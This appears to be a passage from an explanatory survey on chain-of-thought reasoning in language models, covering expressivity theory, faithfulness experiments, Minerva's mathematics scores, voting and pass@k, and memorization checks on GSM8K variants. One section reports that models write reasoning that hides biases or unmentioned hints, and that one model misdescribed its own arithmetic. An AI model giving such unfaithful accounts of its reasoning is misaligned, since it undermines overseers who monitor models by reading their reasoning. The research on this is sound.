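How much a chain can add depends on how its length grows with the length of the problem. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, worked out what a transformer can compute at several rates of growth. The table summarises their results for an input of n tokens, and its middle column gives the approximate number of steps for 1,000 tokens, ignoring constant factors.

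| Steps | For 1,000 tokens | What becomes possible |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | Only problems in TC⁰, the class for one pass |
| Logarithm of n | 10 | At most a little more |
| n | 1,000 | Following any system with a fixed number of states, such as the cups |
| n² | 1,000,000 | Finding whether one-way roads lead from one town to another |
| Any fixed power of n | no single figure | Every problem in P, and nothing else |

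These separations assume that the complexity classes involved differ, as most theorists do. Merrill and Sabharwal could not name any reasoning problem for which a logarithmic number of steps would help.

Li and colleagues' proof for a similar case shows why so few steps add little. Suppose each written token is a 0 or a 1. Ten tokens can form only 1,024 different chains. A wide enough circuit can try all of them in parallel, check which one the model would have written, and output the corresponding answer. Extra width can therefore replace the depth that such a short chain adds. This approach is impractical for a thousand tokens, because they can form 2¹⁰⁰⁰ chains, far too many to try.

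Merrill and Sabharwal's construction for a linear number of steps works as in the first cups table. Each token the model writes names the current state. In every pass, attention counts the states written so far and uses that count to fetch the next input symbol, and the rest of the layer looks up the new state.

A similar construction imitates a Turing machine, the standard theoretical model of a computer, which moves along a tape and reads and writes symbols. The model writes one token for each change to the tape and, to read a position, looks back for the most recent change there. The machine's running time becomes the length of the chain, so a polynomial number of steps covers all of P. Merrill and Sabharwal add that running a large model for that many passes is probably impractical.

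Li and colleagues show that T written tokens are enough for a model to evaluate any circuit with T gates. One such circuit flips its first input, then checks whether the result and the second input are both 1. Given 0 and 1, the model writes 1 for the first gate and 1 for the second. For each gate, attention retrieves the inputs, however far back they are, and the layer computes the gate's output.

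*Towards Revealing the Mystery behind Chain of Thought* (Feng, Zhang et al., 2023) studies arithmetic expressions with brackets, such as 6 + (4 × 8), calculated with remainders so that the numbers stay small. Under the usual assumptions, no network with a fixed number of layers and a reasonable width can evaluate expressions of every length in one pass. But five layers are enough if the model writes out the steps, doing one operation at a time and copying the rest of the expression, from 6 + (4 × 8) to 6 + 32 to 38. Four layers are enough to solve systems of linear equations by eliminating one unknown at a time. Feng and colleagues explain this by "effective depth", which grows with the number of tokens written and so is not limited to the number of layers.

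Theorists have also begun to study the minimum number of written steps needed to solve a problem. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), an overview of the field, mentions lower bounds on this number for a range of common algorithmic problems. If a model reliably solved long problems of some type in fewer steps than the bound, it would have to be doing something other than solving the general problem.

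### Why suitable weights are not enough

In all these constructions, somebody chose the weights by hand, which proves that such weights exist. Merrill and Sabharwal's attention head, for instance, has weights that make it count the written tokens exactly. Training sets weights differently. If a rough rule predicts the training text nearly as well as the exact one, training may produce the rough rule. If the text seldom shows the steps in full, the model has little to learn them from.

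Merrill and Sabharwal point out that their positive results show that suitable weights exist, but do not show that training will find them. They add that this caveat does not apply to their limits, because training cannot find weights that do not exist. Li and colleagues' proof is weaker than theirs in one respect, since it allows different weights for every input length and stores the circuit's wiring in the weights.

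Models don't always learn to do what is theoretically possible. In theory, five layers are enough for bracketed arithmetic, but Wei and colleagues found that models with billions of weights did worse when they wrote steps. Nye and colleagues trained a model on only 374 programming tasks to trace real computer programs line by line, and it predicted the correct result for 5% of the test programs. A model trained on the same tasks to give the result directly was correct for 10%. Line-by-line tracing improved with additional training data.

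Results are better when researchers supply the steps. Feng and colleagues trained transformers on arithmetic, equations and two classic optimisation problems. Direct answers were mostly less than 60% accurate, but the models learned complete step-by-step solutions when the training data contained enough of them. Ordinary training can therefore find suitable weights if good demonstrations exist, though the experiments did not test how often internet text provides them.

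### Changing a step to see whether the answer changes

A model may write correct steps without using them to reach its answer. In the cups example, the written positions were 4, 4, 5, 5, 1, 1, 3 and 5. To test whether the model uses them, an experimenter could replace the third with 2 and let the model continue. If the model relies on the written positions, it will continue with 3, 3, 3, 1 and 1, and answer 1. If it worked out the answer in some other way, it will still answer 5.

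*Does Chain-of-Thought Reliance Follow a Scaling Law?* (2026) ran this test on problems in which the question fixes every intermediate state. The researchers replaced one state in the model's own chain with a wrong but possible one, and measured how often the rest of the chain and the answer followed the change. Larger models followed it more often, regardless of any training after pretraining. Without a chain, even the capable models scored about 4% on average, no better than chance, so they could not have worked out the answer before writing the chain.

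An influential earlier study by Lanham and colleagues (2023) seems to have found the opposite. According to *Does Chain-of-Thought Reliance Follow a Scaling Law?*, they cut chains short, inserted mistakes and paraphrased the steps, and found that on many tasks larger models depended less on their chains. The two results are compatible if the tasks differed in difficulty. A large model can answer many ordinary questions without any steps, so damaging the steps does little harm. But on problems that no model can do in one pass, a larger model is better at following its own steps. The paper also cites a reply to Lanham and colleagues by Bentham and colleagues (2024), who found that the earlier study's measure was strongly correlated with accuracy. Small models often prefer one answer option whatever the chain contains, which can make it look as if they don't depend on the steps.

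Removing a step is a gentler test than changing it. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) reports that on 486 medical questions, removing any single step changed the answer less than 2% of the time. This does not by itself show that the reasoning was decorative, because a low figure is expected whenever the steps overlap or the question repeats the information. If someone deletes the third position from the cups chain, for example, a model can recover it from the second position and the third swap. The evidence would be stronger if the model also answered just as well with no steps at all. Accordingly, the paper calls a chain decorative only if it neither improves accuracy nor contains a step that the answer needs.

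Tests on finished chains have a further weakness. If a chain ends with "The ball is under cup 5" and an experimenter corrupts an earlier position, the model can just copy the 5. *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026) proposes that models usually do this when they read a completed chain, so corruption affects their answer where the text states it, not where the calculation took place. The steps could still have been essential while the model was writing them. Letting the model continue from the altered step, as in the cups test, avoids this problem.

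Altering a step can also produce the opposite error, making the steps seem necessary when they are not. A model that could have found the answer alone may still follow the written steps, so changing them can change its answer. To show that a chain carries the calculation, an experiment has to establish both that the answer depends on the steps in this way and that the model fails without them.

### Where in a chain the answer forms

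*Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (Scalena, Candussio and colleagues, 2026) looked for the point at which reasoning models settle on an answer. It measured the probability of the final answer after every step in the output of several model families. The models typically made a series of passing guesses, then switched to a stable, confident answer, often within a single step and well before the end of the chain. Later steps left the probability unchanged, and stopping after the switch shortened the chains by up to 55% with a negligible loss of accuracy.

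*Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) found a similar point 70–85% of the way through the chain, after which further text had little influence or even did harm. On the same tasks, the answers of a Llama and a DeepSeek model depended on their steps, while a Gemma model reached high accuracy even though its steps had no positive influence by the paper's measure. The study used 100 problems for each of three tasks, two of them artificial. The researchers also acknowledge that cutting chains short gives ambiguous evidence. If the answer stays the same without the later steps, those steps may have been useless, or the earlier ones may already have been enough to produce it.

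That ambiguity affects how we interpret final steps that don't change the answer. In the cups problem, a model that wrote all eight positions and then checked them again would have settled on its answer by the middle of the text. The checking would not change the answer, but the model would still have done the whole calculation in the written steps before it.

Evidence from inside the models supports this for arithmetic. *LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT* (2024) trained probes to read the values of variables from a model's internal activity while it worked through chained equations. The probes generally became accurate a few tokens before the model wrote each value. If the model had solved everything before writing its explanation, all the values would have been available from the start. The *Faithfulness Decay* experiments found that models can hold such information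 without using it, so the timing is suggestive but not proof.

Dependencies between individual steps are harder to establish. *ReasoningFlow* (2026) describes Thought Anchors, a method from Bogdan and colleagues (2025) that stops a model from attending to one step and measures how much the token probabilities in a later step change. *ReasoningFlow* compared these scores with the logical links visible in the text, using chains that QwQ-32B wrote for problems from AIME, a mathematics competition. The scores predicted the links better than chance, but not significantly better than a rule that connects each step to the ones just before it. Either the visible logic is a poor guide to what the network uses, or masking attention is too noisy over long distances to tell.

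### Wrong steps in the examples, and hidden reasons

Examples with faulty reasoning raise a different doubt. *Towards Understanding Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (2022) altered the worked examples in the prompt. In one version, the example question mentioned 32 and 42, but the solution below it added 19 and 31 to get 50. The steps followed from one another but were unrelated to the question. Li and colleagues cite such work as evidence that incorrect steps in the examples also help.

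This result concerns only the steps in the examples, so it does not show that the content of the model's own steps is unimportant. If the examples mainly show the model that an answer should begin with some working, faulty ones can do that too, just as randomly labelled reviews can still show a model that the task is to judge sentiment.

A chain can also misrepresent why the model gave its answer. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* cites Turpin and colleagues (2023), who found models following biased patterns while writing reasoning that seemed independent of them, and Chen and colleagues (2025), who found models not mentioning that they had used a hint. Claude 3.5 Haiku similarly described carrying a 1, although its network had not done so. These findings make reading a model's reasoning a less reliable way to monitor it. They are less damaging to the claim that models can use written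 steps to calculate, because a model with a hint has a quicker way to reach the answer, while a model tracking five cups through a long list of swaps usually does not.

*CoT is Not True Reasoning, It Is Just a Tight Constraint* (2025) objects more generally, arguing on theoretical grounds that a chain of thought makes a model imitate the form of reasoning it saw in training, which differs from abstract reasoning. But imitation does not rule out calculation. A child who copies the layout of column addition and fills in the right digits has added two numbers. The objection is stronger where a model reproduces a whole solution it has seen before, or where a familiar pattern leads it to a wrong result on an unusual problem.

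### The same steps in different models

Whether a model needs written steps to reach the answer depends on the model as well as the problem. Claude Opus 4.5 could work out (4 + 17) × 2 + 7 in a single forward pass, so its answer might not depend on any steps it writes. A model of GPT-3's ability would have needed to write down the 21 before it could continue.

Difficulty should be measured against what a model can do in one pass. On easy problems, written steps barely change the score, and altering them may not affect the answer. As the number of dependent operations grows, accuracy without steps falls towards chance, and any success with steps has to come from what the model wrote.

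## Minerva's mathematics scores and what produced them

Minerva wrote out its solutions step by step, so it could spread its calculations over multiple passes. Lewkowycz, Andreassen and colleagues reported in *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models* (2022) that it correctly answered 50.3% of the problems in MATH, a collection of 12,000 competition-style problems at middle and high school level. The best previously published score was 6.9%. Minerva's score reflects the abilities of the existing model it was built on, extra training on technical text, and a vote over 64 solutions to each problem, and memorized answers could also have contributed.

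### From PaLM to Minerva

The researchers further trained three PaLM models, with 8 billion, 62 billion and 540 billion weights. The new corpus contained 38.5 billion tokens of mathematical text, 21 billion from scientific papers and 17.5 billion from web pages, plus a small share of general text. Dyer and Gur-Ari (2022), two of the researchers, explain in their blog post *Minerva* that standard text cleaning often removes the symbols and formatting that give a formula its meaning. The Minerva corpus kept them, so the models were trained on complete equations.

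The largest model received the least training on mathematical material. The 62-billion-parameter model processed enough text to cover this material nearly three times, while the 540-billion-parameter model processed enough to cover less than two-thirds of it.

For MATH, every prompt began with the same four solved problems. The model then wrote a solution of up to 512 tokens, without a calculator or other tools. A program graded only the final answer and accepted equivalent forms, such as 1/√3 and √3/3.

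The table separates the effects of size, extra training and voting. The undergraduate set contains 272 science and mathematics problems that the researchers collected from MIT's online course materials. MMLU-STEM is the science and mathematics part of the multiple-choice test MMLU.

| Test | Weights | PaLM | Minerva | Minerva with voting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 8 billion | 1.5% | 14.1% | 25.4% |
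| MATH | 62 billion | 4.4% | 27.6% | 43.4% |
| MATH | 540 billion | 8.8% | 33.6% | 50.3% |
| Undergraduate | 8 billion | 1.5% | 7.7% | 12.5% |
| Undergraduate | 62 billion | 5.9% | 12.9% | 23.5% |
| Undergraduate | 540 billion | 7.1% | 17.6% | 30.8% |
| GSM8K | 8 billion | 4.1% | 16.2% | 28.4% |
| GSM8K | 62 billion | 33.0% | 52.4% | 68.5% |
| GSM8K | 540 billion | 56.5% | 58.8% | 78.5% |
| MMLU-STEM | 8 billion | 22.0% | 35.6% | 43.4% |
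| MMLU-STEM | 62 billion | 39.1% | 53.9% | 63.5% |
| MMLU-STEM | 540 billion | 58.7% | 63.9% | 75.0% |

On MATH, the extra training raised the largest model's score from 8.8% to 33.6%, and voting raised it to 50.3%. Size mattered less than training here, since the smallest Minerva scored 14.1%, well above a PaLM model with more than 60 times as many weights.

On GSM8K, the extra training on technical text raised the largest model's score only from 56.5% to 58.8%, and voting then raised it to 78.5%. PaLM had already reached 74.4% with a vote over 40 solutions, so the technical text accounts for little of Minerva's final score. GSM8K problems need everyday language and simple arithmetic, which a very large model could have learned from general text. The smaller PaLM models had more left to learn, and the 62-billion-parameter version gained 19 points from the extra training.

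The MMLU-STEM score rose from 63.9% without voting to 75.0% with it, but the models also wrote out their reasoning before answering in the voting setup, instead of picking an option directly. Some of the rise may therefore come from the written steps.

The gain on MATH could reflect new methods, familiarity with the notation, or just a better idea of what a solution looks like. Further training on MATH's own practice problems improved PaLM significantly but did not improve Minerva, so Minerva had apparently already learned from the technical text whatever those problems could teach. Whichever explanation is right, the gain came from changing the model's weights. Solved examples in the prompt left PaLM far below Minerva's score, so Minerva's results are weak evidence for reading (c), learning a new task within the context.

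In the abstract of the published paper, Lewkowycz and colleagues write that the model can answer "nearly a third" of the undergraduate problems, but the abstract on the conference website has "nearly a quarter". Neither version explains the difference. In the table, the largest model solved 30.8% with voting and the middle one 23.5%, so the website may have kept an abstract from before the largest model's results were ready. Both abstracts describe results with voting. In a single attempt, the largest model solved 17.6%.

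### Voting over many solutions

For the vote on MATH, the largest model wrote 64 solutions to each problem, choosing its tokens partly at random so that the solutions differed. A program then counted the final answers and kept the most common one.

Suppose the right answer to a problem is 12, and the model reaches it in a third of its solutions. Of 60 solutions, 20 give 12, seven give 24, six give 6 and five give 10, and the other 22 give answers that each occur at most four times. The answer 12 still wins the vote easily, because the many ways to get a problem wrong seldom lead to the same number.

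Voting fails when most solutions share a mistake. If the model often misreads the question in the same way and 36 of the 60 solutions end in 24, the correct answer, 12, loses even though a third of the solutions reach it. Voting lowers the expected score on this problem, because a single solution picked at random would be right a third of the time.

More formally, the probability that a model gives the answer a is the total probability of all the solutions s that end in a:

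P(a | problem) = Σ P(s | problem)

Voting estimates which answer has the highest total probability across all the solutions that reach it. In a single attempt, Minerva instead chose the most probable token at every step, which produces one solution whose answer may not have the highest total. Voting needs few samples. On MATH, 64 solutions gave 97% of the accuracy reached with a much larger number, and on GSM8K 16 were enough. The 50.3% score on MATH therefore means roughly that Minerva's most probable answer was correct on half of the problems.

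The vote chooses among finished solutions without needing an answer key. It adds no steps to any calculation, because the model generates each solution separately, without access to the others. It requires short answers that a program can compare, so it would not work for proofs. The researchers also tried choosing the solutions to which the model assigned the highest probability, but this worked much less well.

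### One right answer in 256 attempts

Pass@k gives credit for a single right answer, even if all the other solutions agree on a wrong one. If a model is right with probability p on each attempt, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

The table applies this to the two imaginary cases above and to a third problem that the model hardly ever gets right.

| Right answer | Most common wrong answer | One attempt | Vote over 64 | Pass@64 |
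|---|---|---|---|---|
| 33% | 12% | 33% | almost always right | almost 100% |
| 33% | 60% | 33% | almost always wrong | almost 100% |
| 2% | 30% | 2% | almost always wrong | 73% |

Minerva's score on MATH depends heavily on how its answers are counted. The 62-billion-parameter model solved 27.6% of the problems in one attempt and 43.4% by voting, which takes the most common answer from many attempts. Its pass@256, the share of problems for which at least one of 256 attempts was correct, was 84.5%. On about four problems in ten, the model produced the right answer at least once but a wrong answer won the vote.

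Some of those right answers were luck, because many MATH answers are small whole numbers that a faulty solution can reach by accident. If 1% of a model's faulty solutions do so, 256 faulty solutions have a 92% chance of including at least one right answer. Lewkowycz and colleagues inspected solutions to problems where the vote failed and only one attempt had the right answer. They estimated that about 30% of these were false positives, meaning right answers with wrong or incomplete reasoning. Excluding false positives, they estimated pass@256 at more than 68%.

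With only one attempt, the model is much less likely to reach a right answer by luck. The researchers took 100 random MATH problems, 20 from each of the five difficulty levels, and read the 62-billion-parameter model's solutions. The share of right answers with faulty reasoning was below 5% at levels 1 and 3, 10% at level 2, 15% at level 4 and 30% at level 5. They estimate the overall rate at 8%. Excluding those answers would lower the model's score from 27.6% to about 25%.

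The figure for the hardest level is very uncertain. All the rates are multiples of 5%, as they would be if the researchers had read 20 right answers per level. If so, 30% is six solutions out of 20, and the true rate could be anywhere from about 12% to 54%. Still, the rise with difficulty is a reason to be cautious about scores on harder tests, where people are most likely to take a right answer as proof of a long calculation.

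Even a solution that the researchers chose to display contains a slip. A Polish exam question asks for a proof that (a² + b²)/2 is greater than ((a + b)/2)² whenever a and b differ. Minerva correctly reduces this to (a − b)² > 0, but its solution includes the false claim that this holds for all a and b. The inequality fails when a and b are equal, which is why the question excludes that case. A program that compares final answers could not detect this error.

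### Wrong reasoning and wrong arithmetic

Dyer and Gur-Ari report that about half of the mistakes in a sample were calculation errors and half were reasoning errors. In one reasoning error, the model has to find how many free throws a player made at her first practice. It correctly halves 48 to get the number for the fourth practice, but stops there and gives that as the number for the first.

A more detailed count covers 201 problems that the 62-billion-weight model solved and the 8-billion-weight model did not:

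| The smaller model's mistake | Problems |
|---|---|
| Incorrect reasoning | 82 |
| Incorrect calculation | 70 |
| Misunderstood the question | 22 |
| Used an incorrect fact | 16 |
| Solution too short | 4 |
| Invented mathematical objects | 4 |

The published counts add up to 198. The researchers included only problems on which both models had a fairly clear favourite answer. The smaller model was right and the larger one wrong on just 15 of these problems. The counts therefore show what improved with size and may not represent the mistakes of the largest Minerva.

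The 70 calculation errors, like GPT-3's missed carries, fit the idea that the model was calculating its answers, since a recited solution would normally have correct arithmetic. The model gave an answer without showing any steps in only four of the failures.

Lewkowycz and colleagues also tested the largest model on plain addition. It got more than 80% of ten-digit sums and more than 20% of 18-digit sums right, while GPT-3 got 9.3% of five-digit sums right. Differences in how the two models split numbers into tokens may explain part of the improvement. As with GPT-3, accuracy fell faster with length than it would if every column had the same chance of an error. A constant error rate per column that gives 80% accuracy on ten digits would give 67% on 18.

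### Three checks for memorized solutions

The researchers checked the 62-billion-parameter Minerva model for signs that it had memorized the MATH benchmark. This model had been trained on the mathematical text several times. The largest model had been trained on less of it, but may have needed fewer repetitions to memorize something.

Minerva's developers first searched the training text for test problems. They took the 100 correctly solved problems on which the right answer received the most votes, expecting any memorized problems to be among them. They compared these with 500-character stretches of the mathematical web pages using BLEU, which measures how many short word sequences two texts share, and read the 250 closest matches. Many came from homework-help sites, but none contained any of the 100 problems.

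This search did not cover the scientific papers or PaLM's original training data. Some MATH problems are on the web, so the original data may have included them. PaLM's score of 8.8% limits how much that could have helped directly, although the later training that produced Minerva might have made partly memorized solutions easier to reproduce.

The researchers also altered either the wording or the numbers in 20 problems that the model had solved by voting. The model's solutions were right about as often after the changes as before. A model that had memorized only the answers should have done much worse when the numbers changed.

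Twenty problems are too few to rule out that Minerva had memorized a sizeable minority of the problems it solved. If it had memorized a share p of them, a random sample of 20 would contain no memorized problems with probability (1 − p)²⁰, which is 5% when p is about 14%. So even if none of the 20 was memorized, the true share could be as high as about 14% at the 95% confidence level. Later researchers have altered far larger sets of problems.

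Finally, the researchers compared the model's solutions with MATH's reference solutions. On 160 of the 5,000 test problems, at least one of the model's 256 attempts was correct and scored 80 or more out of 100 for overlap with the reference. Most of these solutions were short, and short correct solutions tend to resemble one another. When the researchers discarded the solutions most similar to the reference and counted the votes again, the model's MATH score stayed about the same, even with a fairly low cutoff for similarity.

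Minerva's solutions could differ greatly from the reference solutions. In one problem, a particle is at the point (3 sin(t/4), 3 cos(t/4)) at time t, and the task is to find its speed. In the reference solution, the particle travels around a circle of radius 3 once every 8π units of time, so its speed is 6π/8π = 3/4. Minerva instead differentiated the position to get a velocity of (¾ cos(t/4), −¾ sin(t/4)), then used the identity cos² + sin² = 1 to calculate its length as 3/4.

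The comparison with MATH's reference solutions is good evidence that Minerva was not reciting them. Lewkowycz and colleagues note that the model could also have memorized other solutions to the same questions, which this comparison cannot detect. Testing the model on altered problems can detect such memorization, at least when the numbers change, but there were only 20 altered problems. Together, the checks make it unlikely that recited solutions explain most of the MATH score, though they do not cover the other benchmarks in the table.

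### Recalled facts inside a calculation

Lewkowycz and colleagues do report that Minerva's solutions use recalled intermediate facts, such as the values of square roots and trigonometric identities, which they call "crucial elements of model solutions".

A question from an Indian entrance exam shows how much work such a fact can save. The variance of the first n natural numbers is 10, the variance of the first m even natural numbers is 16, and the question asks for m + n. Variance measures how widely numbers spread around their average. Minerva wrote down two formulas without deriving them, then solved for n and m:

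- (n² − 1)/12 = 10, so n² = 121 and n = 11.
- 4(m² − 1)/12 = 16, so m² = 49 and m = 7.
- The answer is 11 + 7 = 18.

One reader with a mathematics degree, who had not known the variance formula, suspected that the model had memorized it. The reader thought most people would have to derive it on the spot, and worried that Minerva had learned facts that are useful in exams but rarely elsewhere, which might inflate its score.

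The doubt is reasonable, although Minerva still had to apply the formula to the numbers in the question. A model that recalls the formula has much less to work out than a student who starts from the definition of variance, so a question's difficulty for people is a poor guide to how much the model calculated.

### Whether reinforcement learning adds new solutions

The strongest models now answer nearly all of MATH correctly, so it no longer distinguishes between them. Researchers still use a 500-problem subset, MATH500, to study smaller models and training methods. Much of that work concerns reinforcement learning, which was not part of Minerva's training. In the usual version for mathematics, a model writes several solutions to a problem, and a program gives each one a reward of 1 if its final answer is right and 0 otherwise. Training then makes the rewarded solutions more probable and the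 others less so. Like the program that graded Minerva's answers, this one normally ignores the steps.

Reinforcement learning might teach a model new ways to solve problems, or it might only make the model more likely to write solutions it could already produce. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) used pass@k to distinguish between these possibilities in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. They compared base models, mainly from the Qwen2.5 family with 7 to 32 billion weights, with versions trained by reinforcement learning. The tests included GSM8K, MATH500 and a benchmark from the Minerva paper.

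The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the base models overtook them on every benchmark when given tens or hundreds of attempts. On the Minerva benchmark, the 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 points ahead at 128 attempts.

This can happen with just two problems. Suppose a base model solves the first 10% of the time and the second 2% of the time. After training, it solves the first 80% of the time and never solves the second. Its average score on a single attempt rises from 6% to 40%. But given 256 attempts at each problem, the base model would almost certainly solve both, while the trained model could solve only the first.

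Since lucky answers had inflated Minerva's pass@256, Yue and colleagues checked some of the written solutions by hand. They looked at 25 GSM8K problems that the base model had solved in less than 5% of its attempts, and found at least one sound solution for 24 of them. On the harder AIME competition problems, they found at least one sound solution in five of six clear cases. They found the same pattern in programming, where a model is very unlikely to pass all the tests by luck.

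Yue and colleagues conclude that current reinforcement learning does not produce fundamentally new reasoning. As evidence, they report that the base model gave high probability to solutions written by the trained model, though they measured this on only two problems. By contrast, training on solutions from a stronger model raised pass@k at both small and large numbers of attempts. Yue and colleagues leave open whether much more reinforcement learning could eventually take a model beyond what its base version can do, which matters because today's leading models are far larger than the ones they tested.

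If they are right, reinforcement learning resembles voting in that both make a model more likely to give an answer it could already reach. That would not count against in-context computation, because a sound solution that appears once in a hundred attempts contains the same calculation as one that appears nearly every time. But a higher score after such training may then reflect greater reliability, without any increase in what the model can calculate.

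Other papers dispute the conclusion about new ability. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) confirms that base models catch up on pass@k, but argues that flawed solutions inflate their scores. It proposes CoT-Pass@K, which counts an attempt only if both the answer and the written steps are correct, and concludes that reinforcement learning encourages correct reasoning. The comparison used one pair of 32-billion-weight models, and a smaller language model judged the steps, so its mistakes could affect the result. The paper's theory applies to the training problems and does not guarantee that better reasoning carries over to all others. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) also argues that reinforcement learning can extend a model's ability beyond its base version's, using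 a curriculum, or planned sequence of training problems.

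## New and altered problems as a check on memory

Minerva's developers altered only 20 problems to check for memorized solutions. Other researchers altered thousands, wrote new ones, or counted how often the numbers in a problem occur in the training text. These tests rule out different ways of relying on memory. The table shows each test applied to the question "A pencil costs 40 cents. How much do 6 pencils cost?"

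| Test | Example | What a good result would rule out |
|---|---|---|
| Compare common and rare numbers | 6 pencils at 40 cents, then 7 at 83 cents | A method that works only for familiar numbers |
| Write a new problem of the same kind | "A bus ticket costs 3 dollars. How much do 9 tickets cost?" | A stored answer |
| Change the names and numbers | "A pen costs 70 cents. How much do 8 pens cost?" | A stored answer to the original |
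| Add an irrelevant detail | "Two of the pencils are blue." | A habit of using every number in the question |
| Change the rules | Give the answer in base 9 | Dependence on the usual version of the task |
| Replace words with symbols | "One e1 costs 40 e2. How much do 6 e1 cost?" | Dependence on what the words mean |

A poor result is harder to interpret than a good one, because most of these changes can also make a problem harder.

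### Common and rare numbers

A model that has learned a general method of multiplication should be about as accurate on rare numbers as on common ones. *Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Reasoning* (Razeghi, Logan and colleagues, 2022) tested this on GPT-J and two smaller models. Their training text is public, so the researchers could count how often each number occurs in it.

In each problem, the first number was below 100 and the second was between 1 and 50. The researchers calculated the average accuracy for each first number, then compared the most common 10% of these numbers with the rarest 10%. The table gives GPT-J's results. In the last two rows, # replaced the word "plus", so the model had to work out the operation from the examples.

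| Task | Examples in the prompt | Accuracy | Gap between common and rare numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplication | 2 | 35.9% | 77.6 points |
| Multiplication | 16 | 40.9% | 73.3 points |
| Addition | 2 | 88.2% | 16.8 points |
| Addition | 16 | 88.6% | 16.4 points |
| Addition written with # | 2 | 7.8% | 18.1 points |
| Addition written with # | 16 | 26.2% | 38.5 points |

The gap in multiplication accuracy between common and rarer numbers is very large, given that even the rarer ones occur millions of times in the training text. The gap rose to 89.9 points with two examples in the prompt when the researchers instead counted how often the first number occurred within a few words of the right answer. Brown and colleagues had searched GPT-3's training data only for complete sums, so they could not have found an effect of how often individual numbers occur.

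But common numbers may also be easier to multiply. The number 20 is more common in text than 83, and 20 × 17 requires only multiplying 2 by 17 and appending a zero. Razeghi and colleagues make no causal claim and acknowledge that they may not have eliminated such factors. They recommend experiments that intervene in training, for example by making a number rarer to see whether accuracy falls on problems that contain it.

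They also suggest that the gap tends to grow with more examples because the examples direct the model towards patterns in its training data. A simpler explanation for the # task is that the scores are low. A model that gets nearly everything wrong can't have a large gap, but the gap can grow as the score rises.

The gap disappeared when the rule was very simple. After eight examples, GPT-J converted decades to years, which only requires appending a zero, with 99.6% accuracy, and it was no more accurate on common numbers than on rare ones.

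The multiplication results count against reading (b), a general procedure, but don't rule out reading (a), a calculation specific to the input. Nikankin and colleagues found that language models do arithmetic by combining many partial rules, and a model could easily learn better rules for the numbers it sees most often. The # task also bears on reading (c), learning a task within the context. GPT-J could add, but even with 16 examples it usually failed when it had to work out that # meant addition.

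### New problems of the same kind

Most developers do not publish their training data, so outsiders can't count what appears in it. But they can write problems that did not exist when the model was trained. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) did this for GSM8K, the benchmark of school mathematics problems, in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*. Their new set, GSM1k, contains 1,205 problems, all written by people without help from language models. The researchers kept the set private during the tests.

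The comparison is valid only if the new problems are as hard as the old ones. The problem writers saw three GSM8K problems at a time and wrote new ones that needed the same number of steps. Other people then solved each new problem without seeing the intended answer, and the researchers discarded the problem if the two answers differed. They also removed problems until the sizes of the answers matched those in GSM8K.

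Three further checks found little difference in difficulty:

- People who saw four GSM8K problems and one new one picked out the new one 21.8% of the time, when guessing would give 20%.
- In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.07 GSM8K problems and 4.36 new ones.
- GPT-2 and GPT-NeoX-20B, which could not have been trained on GSM8K, scored about the same on both sets.

Some models did up to 8% worse on the new problems. Nearly all versions of Microsoft's Phi and of Mistral's models showed a drop, while the strongest models of the time showed little or none. Models that assigned a higher probability to the text of GSM8K tended to drop more, which suggests that they had memorized part of it. But the relationship was only moderate (a squared rank correlation of 0.36).

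The strongest models may have avoided a drop because their developers filtered the training data more carefully, or because the models could solve the problems whether or not they had seen them. Zhang and colleagues favour the second explanation. Mistral Large was the only Mistral model without a drop, and the company seems unlikely to have kept the benchmark out of the training data for that model alone.

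Even models with large drops solved many new problems. Phi-2's score fell by 6%, but the model still solved more than half of GSM1k. Memorized answers therefore inflated some scores by a few points and cannot explain most of the performance.

Models that solve new problems may still have relied on memorized patterns. In one GSM1k problem, Lee buys 6 shares at $40 each and wants a total profit of $24, and the question asks for the selling price per share. A model may have seen many problems in which someone buys several items and wants a certain total profit. It could reuse the pattern of dividing the profit by the number of items and adding the purchase price. It would still need to fill in the numbers, 24 ÷ 6 = 4 and 40 + 4 = 44, so a correct answer supports reading (a), but it would not have had to find the method.

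### New names and numbers in old problems

In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned 100 GSM8K problems into templates with blanks for the names and numbers. They filled in each template 50 times, which gave 50 altered versions of the set, and tested 25 models. They also made a version that added to each problem a detail that sounded relevant but did not affect the answer. The table shows some of the results, including those for o1-preview, an early reasoning model from OpenAI.

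| Model | Original problems | New names and numbers | Irrelevant detail added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8b-instruct (Meta) | 74.0% | 74.6% | 18.6% |
| Gemma2-9b-it (Google) | 87.0% | 79.1% | 22.3% |
| Phi-3.5-mini (Microsoft) | 88.0% | 82.1% | 22.4% |
| GPT-4o (OpenAI) | 95.0% | 94.9% | 63.1% |
| o1-preview (OpenAI) | 96.0% | 92.7% | 77.4% |

New names and numbers lowered most scores slightly. Scores stayed closer to the original when only the names changed than when the numbers did. Mirzadeh and colleagues suggest that some models had seen the original problems in training. They also hypothesise that language models imitate reasoning steps from their training data rather than reason logically.

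Some figures in the full results look like copying errors. The base and instruction-tuned versions of Gemma-7b are both listed at 25.6% on the altered problems, although they scored 50% and 33% on the originals. If the base version's figure is wrong, its apparent drop of 24 points, by far the largest in the study, is wrong too.

### Chance and larger numbers

*Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models*, an ICLR Blogposts article by Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov, uses the GSM-Symbolic paper as a case study in poor statistics. They point out that the score on the original problems comes from only 100 questions and so depends partly on chance.

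Phi-3.5-mini scored 88% on the original problems and averaged 82.1% on 50 altered sets, with its score typically varying by about 3.4 points from one set to another. The original problems are also just one set, and a single set that lies 5.9 points above the average is less than two typical deviations away, which is not very unusual. Mirzadeh and colleagues instead tested whether the average differed from exactly 88%. An average of 50 sets has an error of only about 3.4 / √50 = 0.5 points, so their test makes the same 5.9-point difference look very large.

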